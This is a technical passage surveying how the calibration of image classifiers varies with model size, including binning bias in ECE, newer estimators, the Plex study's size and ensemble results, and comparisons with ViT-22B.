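The other error comes from having a limited number of images. Even if a bin's true accuracy equals its average confidence, the accuracy in a sample will be a little higher or lower by chance. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each and makes the chance gaps larger, which could also explain some of the increase that Kumar and colleagues saw.

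### Why the bias depends on accuracy

Minderer and colleagues worked out the second error for squared ECE, which squares the gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. For an image in bin $m$, let $C$ be the model's confidence, and let $A$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bin has true average confidence $\gamma_m$ and true accuracy $\alpha_m$, and a sample of $n_m$ images gives the estimates $\bar c_m$ and $\bar a_m$. The expected squared gap in the sample is

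$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar c_m-\bar a_m)^2\bigr] = (\gamma_m-\alpha_m)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C-A)}{n_m}$$

The first term is the true squared gap and the second is the bias, which is never negative. Squared ECE weights each bin by $n_m/n$, so $n_m$ cancels and the total bias is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(C-A \mid B_m)$$

The sum has one term per bin, so on the same test set 100 bins give roughly seven times the bias of 15.

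To see how accuracy enters, expand the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C-A) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,A)$$

Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)$. The covariance is $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)\,\delta_m$, where $\delta_m$ is the average confidence of the bin's correct predictions minus that of its wrong ones. Substituting both gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(C-A) = \alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)(1-2\delta_m) + \mathrm{Var}(C)$$

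The lemma printed in the paper has $1-\delta_m$ in place of $1-2\delta_m$, but the derivation that follows it gives $1-2\delta_m$, which is correct.

In a narrow bin only $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)$ matters much. If all the confidences lie between 0.80 and 0.82, $\delta_m$ is at most 0.02 and the variance of $C$ is at most 0.0001, while $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)$ is about 0.15. With $\delta_m$ and $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ held fixed, the derivative with respect to accuracy is

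$$(1-2\alpha_m)(1-2\delta_m)$$

This is negative when accuracy is above 50% and $\delta_m$ is below 0.5, so the bias shrinks as accuracy rises. As accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)$ falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

A more accurate model usually has more of its images in high-accuracy bins, so its ECE contains less of this bias. Adding bins therefore raises a small model's ECE more than a large model's, which can reverse the BiT trend.

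### The noise floor for large vision transformers

Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, for which there is a convenient approximation. If a bin is perfectly calibrated and its confidences are nearly equal, the sample gap is roughly normally distributed around zero, and its average size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)}{n_m}}$$

Each of the 100 bins in the 2021 comparison held 400 clean images. With 15 bins, each would have held about 2,667. The table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce in a single perfectly calibrated bin.

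| True accuracy in the bin | Gap with 400 images | Gap with 2,667 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

These gaps are similar in size to the ECEs in the 2021 comparison, which were 0.010 for ViT-B/32 and 0.017 for ViT-H/14. However, each gap in the table is for a single bin, while a model's ECE averages over bins with very different accuracies. ViT-B/32 can have an ECE below 0.016 because many of its predictions have confidences close to 1, where gaps due to chance are small.

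By the same approximation, a perfectly calibrated model with ViT-H/14's accuracy of 88.2% would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.013 across 100 bins of 400 images, however its confidences were spread. ViT-H/14's measured ECE is higher, at 0.017, so it probably has some real miscalibration. For ViT-B/32, with 80.6% accuracy, the limit is about 0.016, so chance could account for all of its measured ECE of 0.010.

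The bias also favours the more accurate model, so removing it would probably widen the difference between the two. The bias is therefore unlikely to have caused the slight rise in ECE with size on clean images.

On corrupted images, the bias strengthens the reported trend because larger models stay more accurate and so have less bias. But the bias shrinks once the true gap is much larger than the noise. In a bin of 400 images with 50% accuracy and a true gap of 0.05, the average measured gap is about 0.0504. Where ECE is high, as under heavy corruption, the bias can explain little of the larger models' advantage.

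The bias is larger on smaller test sets. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so 100 bins hold 100 images each, and a perfectly calibrated bin with 80% accuracy would show an average gap of 0.032 between confidence and accuracy. ImageNet-A has only 75 images per bin. The bias may account for some of the link between error and ECE that Minderer and colleagues found on these sets.

Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) support this account. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues fitted curves to the outputs of ten convolutional networks to create artificial models with known calibration error, then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each. Estimates of calibration error were most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Even with 5,000 images, 15 equal-width bins could overstate the root-mean-square calibration error by 0.02. Equal-count bins, which Minderer and colleagues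 used, consistently had less bias. Equal-width bins put most images in the top bin and leave too few in the others.

### Underconfidence on clean images

A model's average confidence can distort comparisons even with unlimited test images, because an underconfident model can seem better calibrated as image quality drops.

A two-class model might have 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.75 on every clean image, which gives an ECE of 0.10. If blur reduces its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 0.70, its ECE falls to zero. Temperature scaling on the clean images would raise its confidence to 0.85 on those images and about 0.79 on the blurred ones, giving ECEs of zero and 0.09. The unscaled model looks robust to blur only because its accuracy happens to fall to the level of its confidence.

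The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent models, convolutional networks with 8 to 67 million parameters, followed this pattern in the 2021 comparison. They were underconfident on clean images, so they needed temperatures below 1, and their apparent robustness disappeared after temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues suspected that label smoothing was the cause. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability in each training label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target for the true class becomes

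$$1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001. A model that matched this target exactly would have a confidence of about 0.9 even on images it always classified correctly.

In one experiment, EfficientNet-B4 models were trained on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing and evaluated on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, models trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The results for ResNets were similar. Earlier work had reported that label smoothing improves calibration, but in this experiment it only lowered confidence, and a temperature fitted to clean images did that better.

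The same effect could create a false size trend. If the larger models in a family are more underconfident on clean images, their unscaled ECE under corruption will look better for that reason alone. The main size results from 2021 avoid this by using scaled values, but Pinto and colleagues' results do not. In their tests, Swin-L's ECE fell from 0.055 on clean images to 0.021 on ImageNet-R, as expected if the model was underconfident on clean images.

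The comparison of ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/16 is less vulnerable to differences in starting confidence. The models' ECEs on clean data were 0.014 and 0.018, so even if one model was overconfident and the other underconfident, their average gaps between confidence and accuracy differed by at most about 0.03. On ImageNet-A, the larger model's ECE was 0.11 lower, which is probably too much for that difference to explain.

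### Plotting accuracy and calibration together

Minderer and colleagues guarded against a misleading ECE mainly by plotting it against classification error. Models whose ranking by ECE alone changed usually differed so much in accuracy that the Pareto frontier stayed the same.

This helps more with comparing families than with comparing model sizes. Within one family, if ECE falls as models get larger, the largest model beats all the others on both measures and is the only one on the family's frontier. If ECE rises with size, every model is on the frontier. The BiT reversal is a switch between these two cases, so a joint plot shows the problem but not which trend is real.

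NLL and the Brier score avoid the bias from binning, but they also improve with accuracy. One way to isolate calibration is to measure how much the score would improve if the model's probabilities were recalibrated as well as possible. The best recalibration is hard to find from a limited number of images.

### Estimators with less bias

Debiased estimators keep the bins but subtract an estimate of the chance gap. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues analysed a correction from weather forecasting. When a model outputs one fixed confidence per bin, the corrected error is

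$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar c_m-\bar a_m)^2-\frac{\bar a_m(1-\bar a_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the $\alpha_m(1-\alpha_m)/n_m$ part of the bias. With this correction, the number of images needed for a given relative accuracy provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself.

Ordinary ECE has no equally simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues proposed a simulation. It adds random noise to each bin's measured accuracy, records how much the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows, and subtracts that growth from the measured ECE. On ImageNet, with 15 and 100 bins, this brought the estimates closer to the values from a much larger sample.

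The correction removes only part of the bias for well-calibrated models, because the measured accuracy already contains noise before the simulation adds more. In a perfectly calibrated bin with 400 images and 80% accuracy, the correction would reduce the expected gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.016 to about 0.009. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore still have a debiased ECE of 0.009.

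Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method increases the number of equal-count bins until noise stops accuracy from rising from each bin to the next. This method had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic models, but more on perfectly calibrated ones. Debiasing works poorly with equal-width bins. *h-calibration* (2025), a study of recalibration methods, applies it only to equal-count bins because equal-width bins can contain too few examples for a stable correction.

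Two methods from 2026 avoid fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the predictions by confidence and compare neighbours. With $a_i$ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ the confidence, their estimate of squared calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(a_i-c_i)(a_{i+1}-c_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, each factor averages zero whatever its neighbour's value, so the products also average zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring factors in that range tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The expected value never exceeds the true squared error, but it can fall below it when the true gap changes rapidly with confidence. Chatterjee and Barber show that no estimator can be reliable for every possible pattern of miscalibration.

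Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use one part of the test set to learn a function $\hat g$ that predicts accuracy from confidence, then evaluate it on the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the top class is correct, their estimate of ordinary calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\hat g(c_i)-c_i\bigr)\,(a_i-c_i)$$

The function only has to predict whether accuracy is above or below the confidence. Wrong predictions lower the estimate, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which would help show when a low ECE under shift comes from underconfidence on clean images.

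Berta and colleagues tested the estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same examples overestimated this error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in how accurately it estimated the error, so a modest number of equal-count bins may be enough for a single yes-or-no outcome.

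Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, introduced the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), one of the newer measures, which has results for a vision transformer. CKCE covers the probabilities of all classes. For each predicted set of probabilities, it estimates the true label distribution from images with similar predictions and measures how far the prediction is from that estimate. CKCE is less sensitive than ECE to how often a model predicts each confidence. ECE averages gaps over the test images, so it can change when a model makes more predictions at some confidences, even if the gap at each confidence stays the same.

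On ImageNet, a ViT-L/16 had a lower CKCE than a ResNet-50 (0.044 against 0.061, both multiplied by ten), but a higher ECE when ECE was extended to cover all classes (0.389 against 0.316). This version of ECE divides the space of possible probability vectors into bins, which is unreliable with 1,000 classes. When the brightness of 1,000 images was changed in steps from −50% to +50%, the ViT had the lower CKCE at every level, and both models' values barely moved. Under an older kernel measure, which model scored better depended on the brightness level.

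Moskvichev and Sejdinovic treat this stability as an advantage of CKCE because they expected brightness to leave the relation between predictions and labels nearly unchanged, but they did not check that separately. In the 2021 comparison, overconfidence rose with corruption severity, and brightness was one of the corruptions, so CKCE could have stayed flat despite a real change. The ViT and the ResNet also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the result is not evidence about size.

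## Small, base and large models in the Plex reliability study

Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, ran a fairer test of size by training vision transformers in three sizes with the same architecture, patch size and pretraining set. Average calibration error fell as the models grew, on both clean and shifted images. But the models also had two additions meant to improve their confidence estimates, and on shifted images those additions mattered more than a fifteenfold difference in size.

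| Model | Parameters (millions) | Vector length | Layers | Patch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 384 | 12 | 32 |
| Base | 87 | 768 | 12 | 32 |
| Large | 325 | 1,024 | 24 | 32 |

All three models are pretrained on JFT and, unlike the ViTs in the 2021 comparison, use the same patch size. A second Large model, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, helps show the effect of the pretraining data. Later work tried some of Plex's components on ViT-22B, which is much larger than Plex's Large model.

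Tran and colleagues wanted models that do well on many tasks at once. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) stress in their summary, *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, that they tested each model's probabilities without adjusting them for individual tasks. The calibration results are therefore comparable to the unscaled ones from 2021 and, like them, are biased in favour of underconfident models on shifted images.

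### BatchEnsemble

An ordinary ensemble of four networks needs four times the memory and computation of one. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, removed most of that cost by letting the members share their weights. Each layer keeps one weight matrix $W_0$, and member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weight matrix is

$$W_i = W_0 \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is thus the shared weight times $r_{i,a}\,s_{i,b}$. The computer never has to build $W_i$, because

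$$W_i x = r_i \circ \bigl(W_0\,(s_i \circ x)\bigr)$$

It scales the input by $s_i$, applies the shared matrix, and scales the result by $r_i$.

In the Large model, a matrix that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 has about 4.2 million weights. Each ensemble member's two vectors add 5,120 numbers, or 0.12% of that, whereas an ordinary ensemble would need another full matrix for each additional member.

Each member makes its own prediction, and the model averages them. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, the average is 0.75. Confidence therefore falls on images where the members disagree.

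Plex uses BatchEnsemble only in the last two layers, so the ensemble members of the Large model share all weights in the first 22 layers. Tran and colleagues used BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which gave better accuracy, ECE and NLL on ImageNet than using it only in fine-tuning.

### The heteroscedastic last layer

The second addition deals with unreliable labels. ImageNet has about 100 dog breed classes, which *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) gives as an example of classes that human labellers often cannot tell apart. A photograph of a dog is therefore more likely to be mislabelled than one of a fire engine. Label noise that varies from one input to another is called heteroscedastic.

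An ordinary output layer computes a single value for each logit. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, instead placed a normal distribution over the logits, with a mean and a covariance that both depend on the image $x$. The model then averages the softmax over that distribution:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\bigr), \qquad p_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}_k(z/\tau)\bigr]$$

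Researchers tune the temperature $\tau$. The covariance describes which logits vary together and which vary in opposite directions. Collier and colleagues found that it captured confusion between similar classes and between things that often appear in the same picture. With 1,000 classes, the full covariance matrix would have a million entries for every image, so the layer uses a low-rank approximation, which takes less computation.

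With two classes, $\tau = 1$ and a logit difference of exactly 2.2, the confidence is 0.90. If the difference varies around 2.2 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 0.80. The layer can lower the confidence this way for an ambiguous terrier and leave the fire engine at 0.90, whereas temperature scaling would divide both images' logits by the same number.

Collier and colleagues reported that the layer also raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, to 79.3%. Tran and colleagues added it only at fine-tuning, because using it in pretraining as well took more compute and did not clearly improve results on the final tasks.

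### Calibration error by size

Tran and colleagues averaged ECE over two groups of test sets. The clean group was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The second group had six sets. Four contain shifted images: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The other two, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H, contain the original clean images with labels that record how far people disagreed about them. The second average therefore reflects more than calibration under shift.

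The table ranks the models by average ECE. "Plain" means a ViT with neither addition.

| Rank (1 = lowest ECE) | Clean sets | Shifted or relabelled sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plex Large | Plex Large |
| 2 | Large, BatchEnsemble only | Large, BatchEnsemble only |
| 3 | Plex Large, ImageNet-21k | Plex Base |
| 4 | plain Large | Plex Small |
| 5 | Plex Base | plain Large |
| 6 | Plex Small | Plex Large, ImageNet-21k |
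| 7 | plain Large, ImageNet-21k | plain Large, ImageNet-21k |

Within Plex, the larger model has the lower ECE in both columns. The clean result differs from the 2021 comparison, where ECE after temperature scaling rose slightly with size in most families. Both findings can be right because Plex's figures are averages over three datasets, without temperature scaling. All the clean averages were below 0.025, so any trend could only be small, and on CIFAR-10 the Large models' ECE was below 0.01 with or without the additions.

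The results in the second column count more strongly against the idea that larger models are better calibrated. Plain Large had a higher average ECE than Plex Small, although it has about 15 times as many parameters and was pretrained on the same data. At the Large size, the additions cut ECE by about 0.03 on these six sets and roughly halved it on the clean sets.

The ranking includes a plain model only at the Large size, so the trend from Small to Large comes entirely from models with at least one addition. It is also somewhat unclear which additions the smaller models had, because the appendix repeats the exact detection results for Plex Small and Plex Base under the name BatchEnsemble. If those two models lacked the heteroscedastic layer, they differ from Plex Large in method as well as size. The direction of the trend would still be the same, because the Large model with BatchEnsemble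 alone also ranked above both.

NLL followed size much more closely. On clean ImageNet, the Large models with and without the additions all had an NLL of roughly 0.51 to 0.57, while the highest NLL across sizes was about 0.85. On all four shifted ImageNet sets, including ImageNet-C, larger models always had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores. Because the larger models were also more accurate, their better NLL and Brier scores are weak evidence about their calibration.

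### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Tran and colleagues also measured calibration AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Despite its name, it does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy.

| Calibration AUROC | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
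| ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.877 |

On ImageNet the gain from Small to Large is only 0.010. On CIFAR-10 the largest model is clearly the worst.

The most likely reason for the CIFAR-10 drop is that the large model makes so few mistakes. The best models misclassified fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images. With 100 mistakes, each accounts for a hundredth of the AUROC, so five very confident ones could lower it by up to 0.05. A better model also fixes the easy mistakes first, and those it still makes may be on images that look unambiguous but have a wrong label. If so, the drop would be weak evidence about larger models in general, although a user who relied on confidence to catch the last few mistakes would still be worse off.

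Size helped more in a test that also measures accuracy. When a perfect reviewer handled the 0.5% of predictions with the lowest confidence, the combined AUROC on ImageNet was 0.94 for Small, 0.96 for Base and 0.98 for Large. Raising the share to 5% made no difference, so the improvement came mainly from the model's remaining predictions.

### Unknown classes

The main score for open-set recognition, another name for OOD detection, was maximum softmax probability. The street-view house numbers are an easy test because they look nothing like the known images, and the other three tests are harder. Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

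| Known / unknown images | Plex Small | Plex Base | Plex Large | Plain Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet / Places365 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.828 |

AUROC rises with model size in every row. On ImageNet against Places365, it rises by 0.058 from Small to Large, while Plex's additions raise it by 0.003 at the Large size. The additions mattered more than size for calibration under shift, where Plex Small did better than plain Large.

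The choice of score can matter as much as model size. For plain Large, replacing maximum softmax probability with the largest logit raised the AUROC on Places365 from 0.828 to 0.880, nearly as big a gain as going from Small to Large. The same change left Plex Large at 0.831, so the plain model was ahead when both used the largest logit. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score gave 0.923 for Small, 0.966 for Base and 0.984 for Large. Small did better with this score than Base did with maximum softmax probability, and Base with this score did better than Large with maximum softmax probability. Tran and colleagues did not run the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet because fitting and comparing 1,000 classes took too long.

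One set of results breaks the size trend. Tran and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to the pretrained features before any fine-tuning, and Base had a higher AUROC than Large in three of the four CIFAR tests. With CIFAR-10 against house numbers, for example, Base reached 0.797 and Large 0.717. They then subtracted each image's distance to a single distribution fitted to all the known images, regardless of class:

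$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x) = \mathrm{MD}_k(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

This relative Mahalanobis distance discounts features that are unusual for the whole dataset but unrelated to any class. Under this measure, AUROC rose with model size in all four tests, and the Large model reached 0.967 on the test with house numbers. The larger model's features already contained the information needed to detect out-of-distribution images, but the plain Mahalanobis distance used it poorly.

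### What pretraining loss predicts

Larger models usually reach a lower loss in pretraining, but in the Plex study this loss tracked calibration less closely than it tracked most other measures. Tran and colleagues computed the correlation between pretraining validation loss and each evaluation measure, averaged over datasets. Most measures correlated strongly with the loss, and AUROC for unknown classes had an absolute correlation of 0.99. The two exceptions were ECE and calibration AUROC.

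The Plex paper concluded that recognising unknown classes may depend more on how well a model predicts than on any special ability to represent uncertainty. This fits the table above, where the plain Large model nearly matched Plex Large.

Pretraining loss predicts ECE poorly even though ECE falls from Small to Large, because the correlation covers models that differ in their additions as well as their size. An addition can change ECE a good deal without changing pretraining loss much. The heteroscedastic layer, for instance, is added only at fine-tuning, after the pretraining loss is fixed.

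A second analysis used training loss instead of validation loss and grouped the measures into three areas. The correlation with JFT training loss was −0.973 for robustness to shift, −0.982 for adaptation to new tasks and −0.762 for uncertainty. The uncertainty group includes detection of unknown classes, which probably accounts for much of the −0.762. Training loss on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with the uncertainty score (0.038).

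Tran and colleagues also froze the pretrained networks and trained an output layer for each of nine datasets, using only a few labelled images per class. Larger models were more accurate, but calibration was about the same across sizes and methods. Together with the ranking under shift, this result makes it hard to claim that scale alone improves calibration. The Plex results support the narrower claim that a larger model is somewhat better calibrated when the fine-tuning is thorough and the method stays the same.

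### Pretraining on JFT or ImageNet-21k

JFT-pretrained Large models had lower average ECE than the matching ImageNet-21k models, with or without the additions and in both groups of test sets. Under shift, the pretraining data mattered more than the additions, since plain Large with JFT ranked above Plex Large with ImageNet-21k. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data on ECE, but they tested convolutional BiT models after temperature scaling. Either the architecture or the temperature scaling could explain the disagreement.

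Pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave better results than JFT in some tests. On ImageNet against Places365, the ImageNet-21k version of Plex Large had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.831 for JFT, and the plain models differed by a similar amount. The gap was far larger on the pretrained features, where the plain Mahalanobis score for CIFAR-100 against house numbers was 0.956 with ImageNet-21k and 0.586 with JFT. Tran and colleagues suspected that ImageNet-21k has the advantage in tests with few labels because its images are closer to those in the test datasets.

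The Plex study also compared pretraining on 300 million JFT images with pretraining on 4 billion. With ten labelled images per ImageNet class, accuracy levelled off at 73.0% for the smaller set and reached 74.6% for the larger one. This comparison measured only accuracy, not calibration or out-of-distribution detection.

### One large model or four smaller ones

Each step up in model size requires about four times the computation, so one Large model requires roughly as much as an ordinary ensemble of four Base models. Tran and colleagues compared the two on a reliability score from 0 to 100, which averages all the vision measures.

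| Reliability score | One model | Four models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.52 | 82.87 | 83.49 |
| Base | 84.52 | 86.41 | 86.93 |
| Large | 86.92 | 88.40 | 88.69 |

One Large model beats four Base models by 0.51 points, and eight Base models match it but use twice the compute. One Base model also beats eight Small models.

The answer could well be different for calibration under shift. Ensembling sharply reduced ResNet-50's ECE on corrupted images in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, but an improvement like that barely affects the overall score, which mostly reflects how well the models learn new tasks. In a separate test, an ensemble of four plain ViTs scored 2.94 points higher than a single one on adaptation but only 0.73 points higher on uncertainty.

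### What averaging 139 metrics hides

The reliability score converts 139 measures to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes their unweighted mean. It converts ECE to 100 minus its value in percentage points, so halving an ECE of 0.02 adds one point to one measure, a tenth of what a ten-point rise in accuracy on a small dataset adds. The scale for NLL ends at the loss of a uniform guess, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, although a confidently wrong model can have a higher loss.

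This scaling compresses the differences in the uncertainty scores. Across the three sizes and both pretraining sets, the average uncertainty score stayed between about 92 and 93, while the average adaptation score ranged from about 78 to 84. The large model's 4.4-point drop in calibration AUROC on CIFAR-10 lowers the overall score by only 0.03 points. The overall score also counts accuracy several times, because NLL and the Brier score on the same images partly depend on it.

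In tests by Tran and colleagues, switching to a mixture-of-experts ViT raised the overall score from 85.99 to 86.76 but lowered the uncertainty score from 92.71 to 91.97, with calibration as the weak point. This type of model replaces some of the small networks inside its layers with 32 alternatives and sends each patch to only a few of them, which adds many parameters with little extra computation.

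Medical images were another exception. On retina scans from US patients, who were also the source of the training data, Plex Large diagnosed diabetic eye disease with 90.0% accuracy, below the 90.9% of the best single ResNet-50 trained from scratch. On scans from India, taken with different equipment, Plex Large was more accurate (88.8% against 86.8%) and had a lower NLL (0.45 against 1.07).

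## The 22-billion-parameter vision transformer

ViT-22B has about 67 times as many parameters as the Large model in the Plex study. Djolonga and colleagues compared the two on corrupted images and unknown classes, and added ViT-22B to the 2021 plot of calibration against error. ViT-22B did better on nearly every measure, and its ECE on ImageNet-C was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the Large model. However, the two models differ in much more than size, so this is only weak evidence that size itself improves calibration.

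### Why the tests used a softmax loss

JFT arranges its 30,000 labels in a hierarchy, so one image can have several of them. Djolonga and colleagues therefore pretrained ViT-22B with a sigmoid loss, which turns each logit into a separate probability:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z_k)}$$

The model's class probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so a photograph of a terrier could get 0.95 for "dog" and 0.98 for "animal". But ECE and several other uncertainty measures need a single distribution over the classes. For the uncertainty tests, Djolonga and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on ImageNet with a softmax loss instead, as Tran and colleagues had done. Most of the other models in the paper were not fine-tuned this way, so the calibration results may not apply to the versions that produced its main accuracy figures.

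### Corrupted images

The table gives averages over 16 corruption types at five severities, without temperature scaling. Plex-L/32 is the same size as ViT-L/32 but has BatchEnsemble and the heteroscedastic last layer. For the last row, a perfect reviewer handles the 0.5% of predictions with the lowest confidence.

| ImageNet-C | ViT-L/32 | Plex-L/32 | ViT-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 71.3% | 83.7% |
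| NLL | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AUROC with reviewer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

ViT-22B has half the NLL of ViT-L/32, and its error rate is also lower, at 16.3% compared with 29.9%. If NLL had fallen in proportion to the error rate, it would have reached 0.70. The measured value is 0.63, so most of the improvement probably comes from better accuracy.

Accuracy may also explain much of the low ECE. The curve that Minderer and colleagues fitted to ViTs on ImageNet-C gives an ECE of about 0.028 at ViT-L/32's error rate and 0.015 at ViT-22B's. ViT-22B's ECE is close to the curve's value, while ViT-L/32's is nearly twice as high as the curve predicts. The wide gap between the two models therefore seems to come more from ViT-L/32's poor calibration than from exceptionally good calibration in ViT-22B. Temperature scaling may account for some of the mismatch with the curve,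 because the 2021 study relied mainly on scaled values.

Plex-L/32 has only 325 million parameters, but its ECE is close to ViT-22B's, and it is only 1.2 points more accurate than the plain ViT-L/32. Because of rounding, an ECE of 0.02 could be between 0.015 and 0.025, and one of 0.01 between 0.005 and 0.015, so Plex-L/32 and ViT-22B might be almost equally well calibrated. The gap between ViT-L/32 and ViT-22B is at least 0.03, which is too large to be caused by rounding.

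### Patch size, pretraining data and missing controls

ViT-22B uses 14-pixel patches, while ViT-L/32 uses 32-pixel patches. At the 384-pixel resolution of these tests, ViT-22B processes 729 patches per image and ViT-L/32 processes 144.

The paper's results with frozen networks suggest how much patch size could matter. Accuracy on ImageNet was 80.2% for ViT-B/32, 84.2% for ViT-B/16 and 86.7% for ViT-L/16, so the gap between the two patch sizes was larger than the gap between the two model sizes. On ImageNet-A, the Base model's accuracy was 31% with the larger patches and 53% with the smaller ones. These results don't measure calibration, and the models may also differ in pretraining. But ECE on corrupted images usually falls as accuracy rises, so a Large model with smaller patches would probably have had a lower ECE than ViT-L/32.

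Pretraining may also differ. Djolonga and colleagues trained ViT-22B for about three passes over a version of JFT with around 4 billion images, or roughly 11.5 billion images in total. For *Plex*, Tran and colleagues used versions of JFT with up to 4 billion images, and they may have pretrained the Large baseline on a smaller one. Their usual run was also shorter, at about 4 billion images in total. They found that the choice of pretraining set had a large effect on ECE under shift.

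ViT-e, a 3.9-billion-parameter model that already existed, was a much better control. It has the same 14-pixel patches and pretraining data as ViT-22B. After fine-tuning at 384 pixels, both models had an accuracy of 90.44% on clean ImageNet, though ViT-e needed an extra step that averages the weights over the course of training. A clear difference between their ECEs would have been hard to attribute to accuracy, patch size or data.

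Djolonga and colleagues also trained a ViT-L/16, which has 307 million parameters, to imitate ViT-22B's outputs, and it reached 89.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Comparing its calibration with ViT-22B's would have tested the effect of size at nearly equal accuracy, although a model trained to copy another's probabilities might also copy its calibration. The paper reports ImageNet accuracy for both this smaller model and ViT-e, but not ECE or NLL.

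### Clean images

For clean images, Djolonga and colleagues followed the 2021 protocol and reused its plotting code. The paper plots ECE against classification error in two panels, one before temperature scaling and one after. Each panel adds a single point for ViT-22B to the older results for ViT, MLP-Mixer, BiT and four other families.

Djolonga and colleagues report that ViT-22B improves the Pareto frontier in both panels. This doesn't show that the larger model is better calibrated, because the model with the lowest error is always on the frontier, whatever its ECE. To be better calibrated, it would need a lower ECE than the smaller ViTs, such as the 0.017 that Minderer and colleagues measured for ViT-H/14 after scaling. Djolonga and colleagues call the improvement in the trade-off remarkable, which suggests a low ECE, but the paper gives no values for the points.

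Even an exact ECE for ViT-22B might not show how well calibrated it is. With 40,000 images in 100 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 90.4% accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.012 by chance. If ViT-22B's ECE is near 0.01, the test can't distinguish the model from a perfectly calibrated one or rank it against another model with a similar ECE.

### Unknown classes

With ImageNet as the known images and Places365 as the unknown ones, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for ViT-L/32 and 0.88 for ViT-22B. This means that when a known image is paired with an unknown one, the unknown image gets the higher confidence about 12% of the time with ViT-22B, down from about 17% with ViT-L/32. At the Large size, the Plex additions had made no difference to the AUROC.

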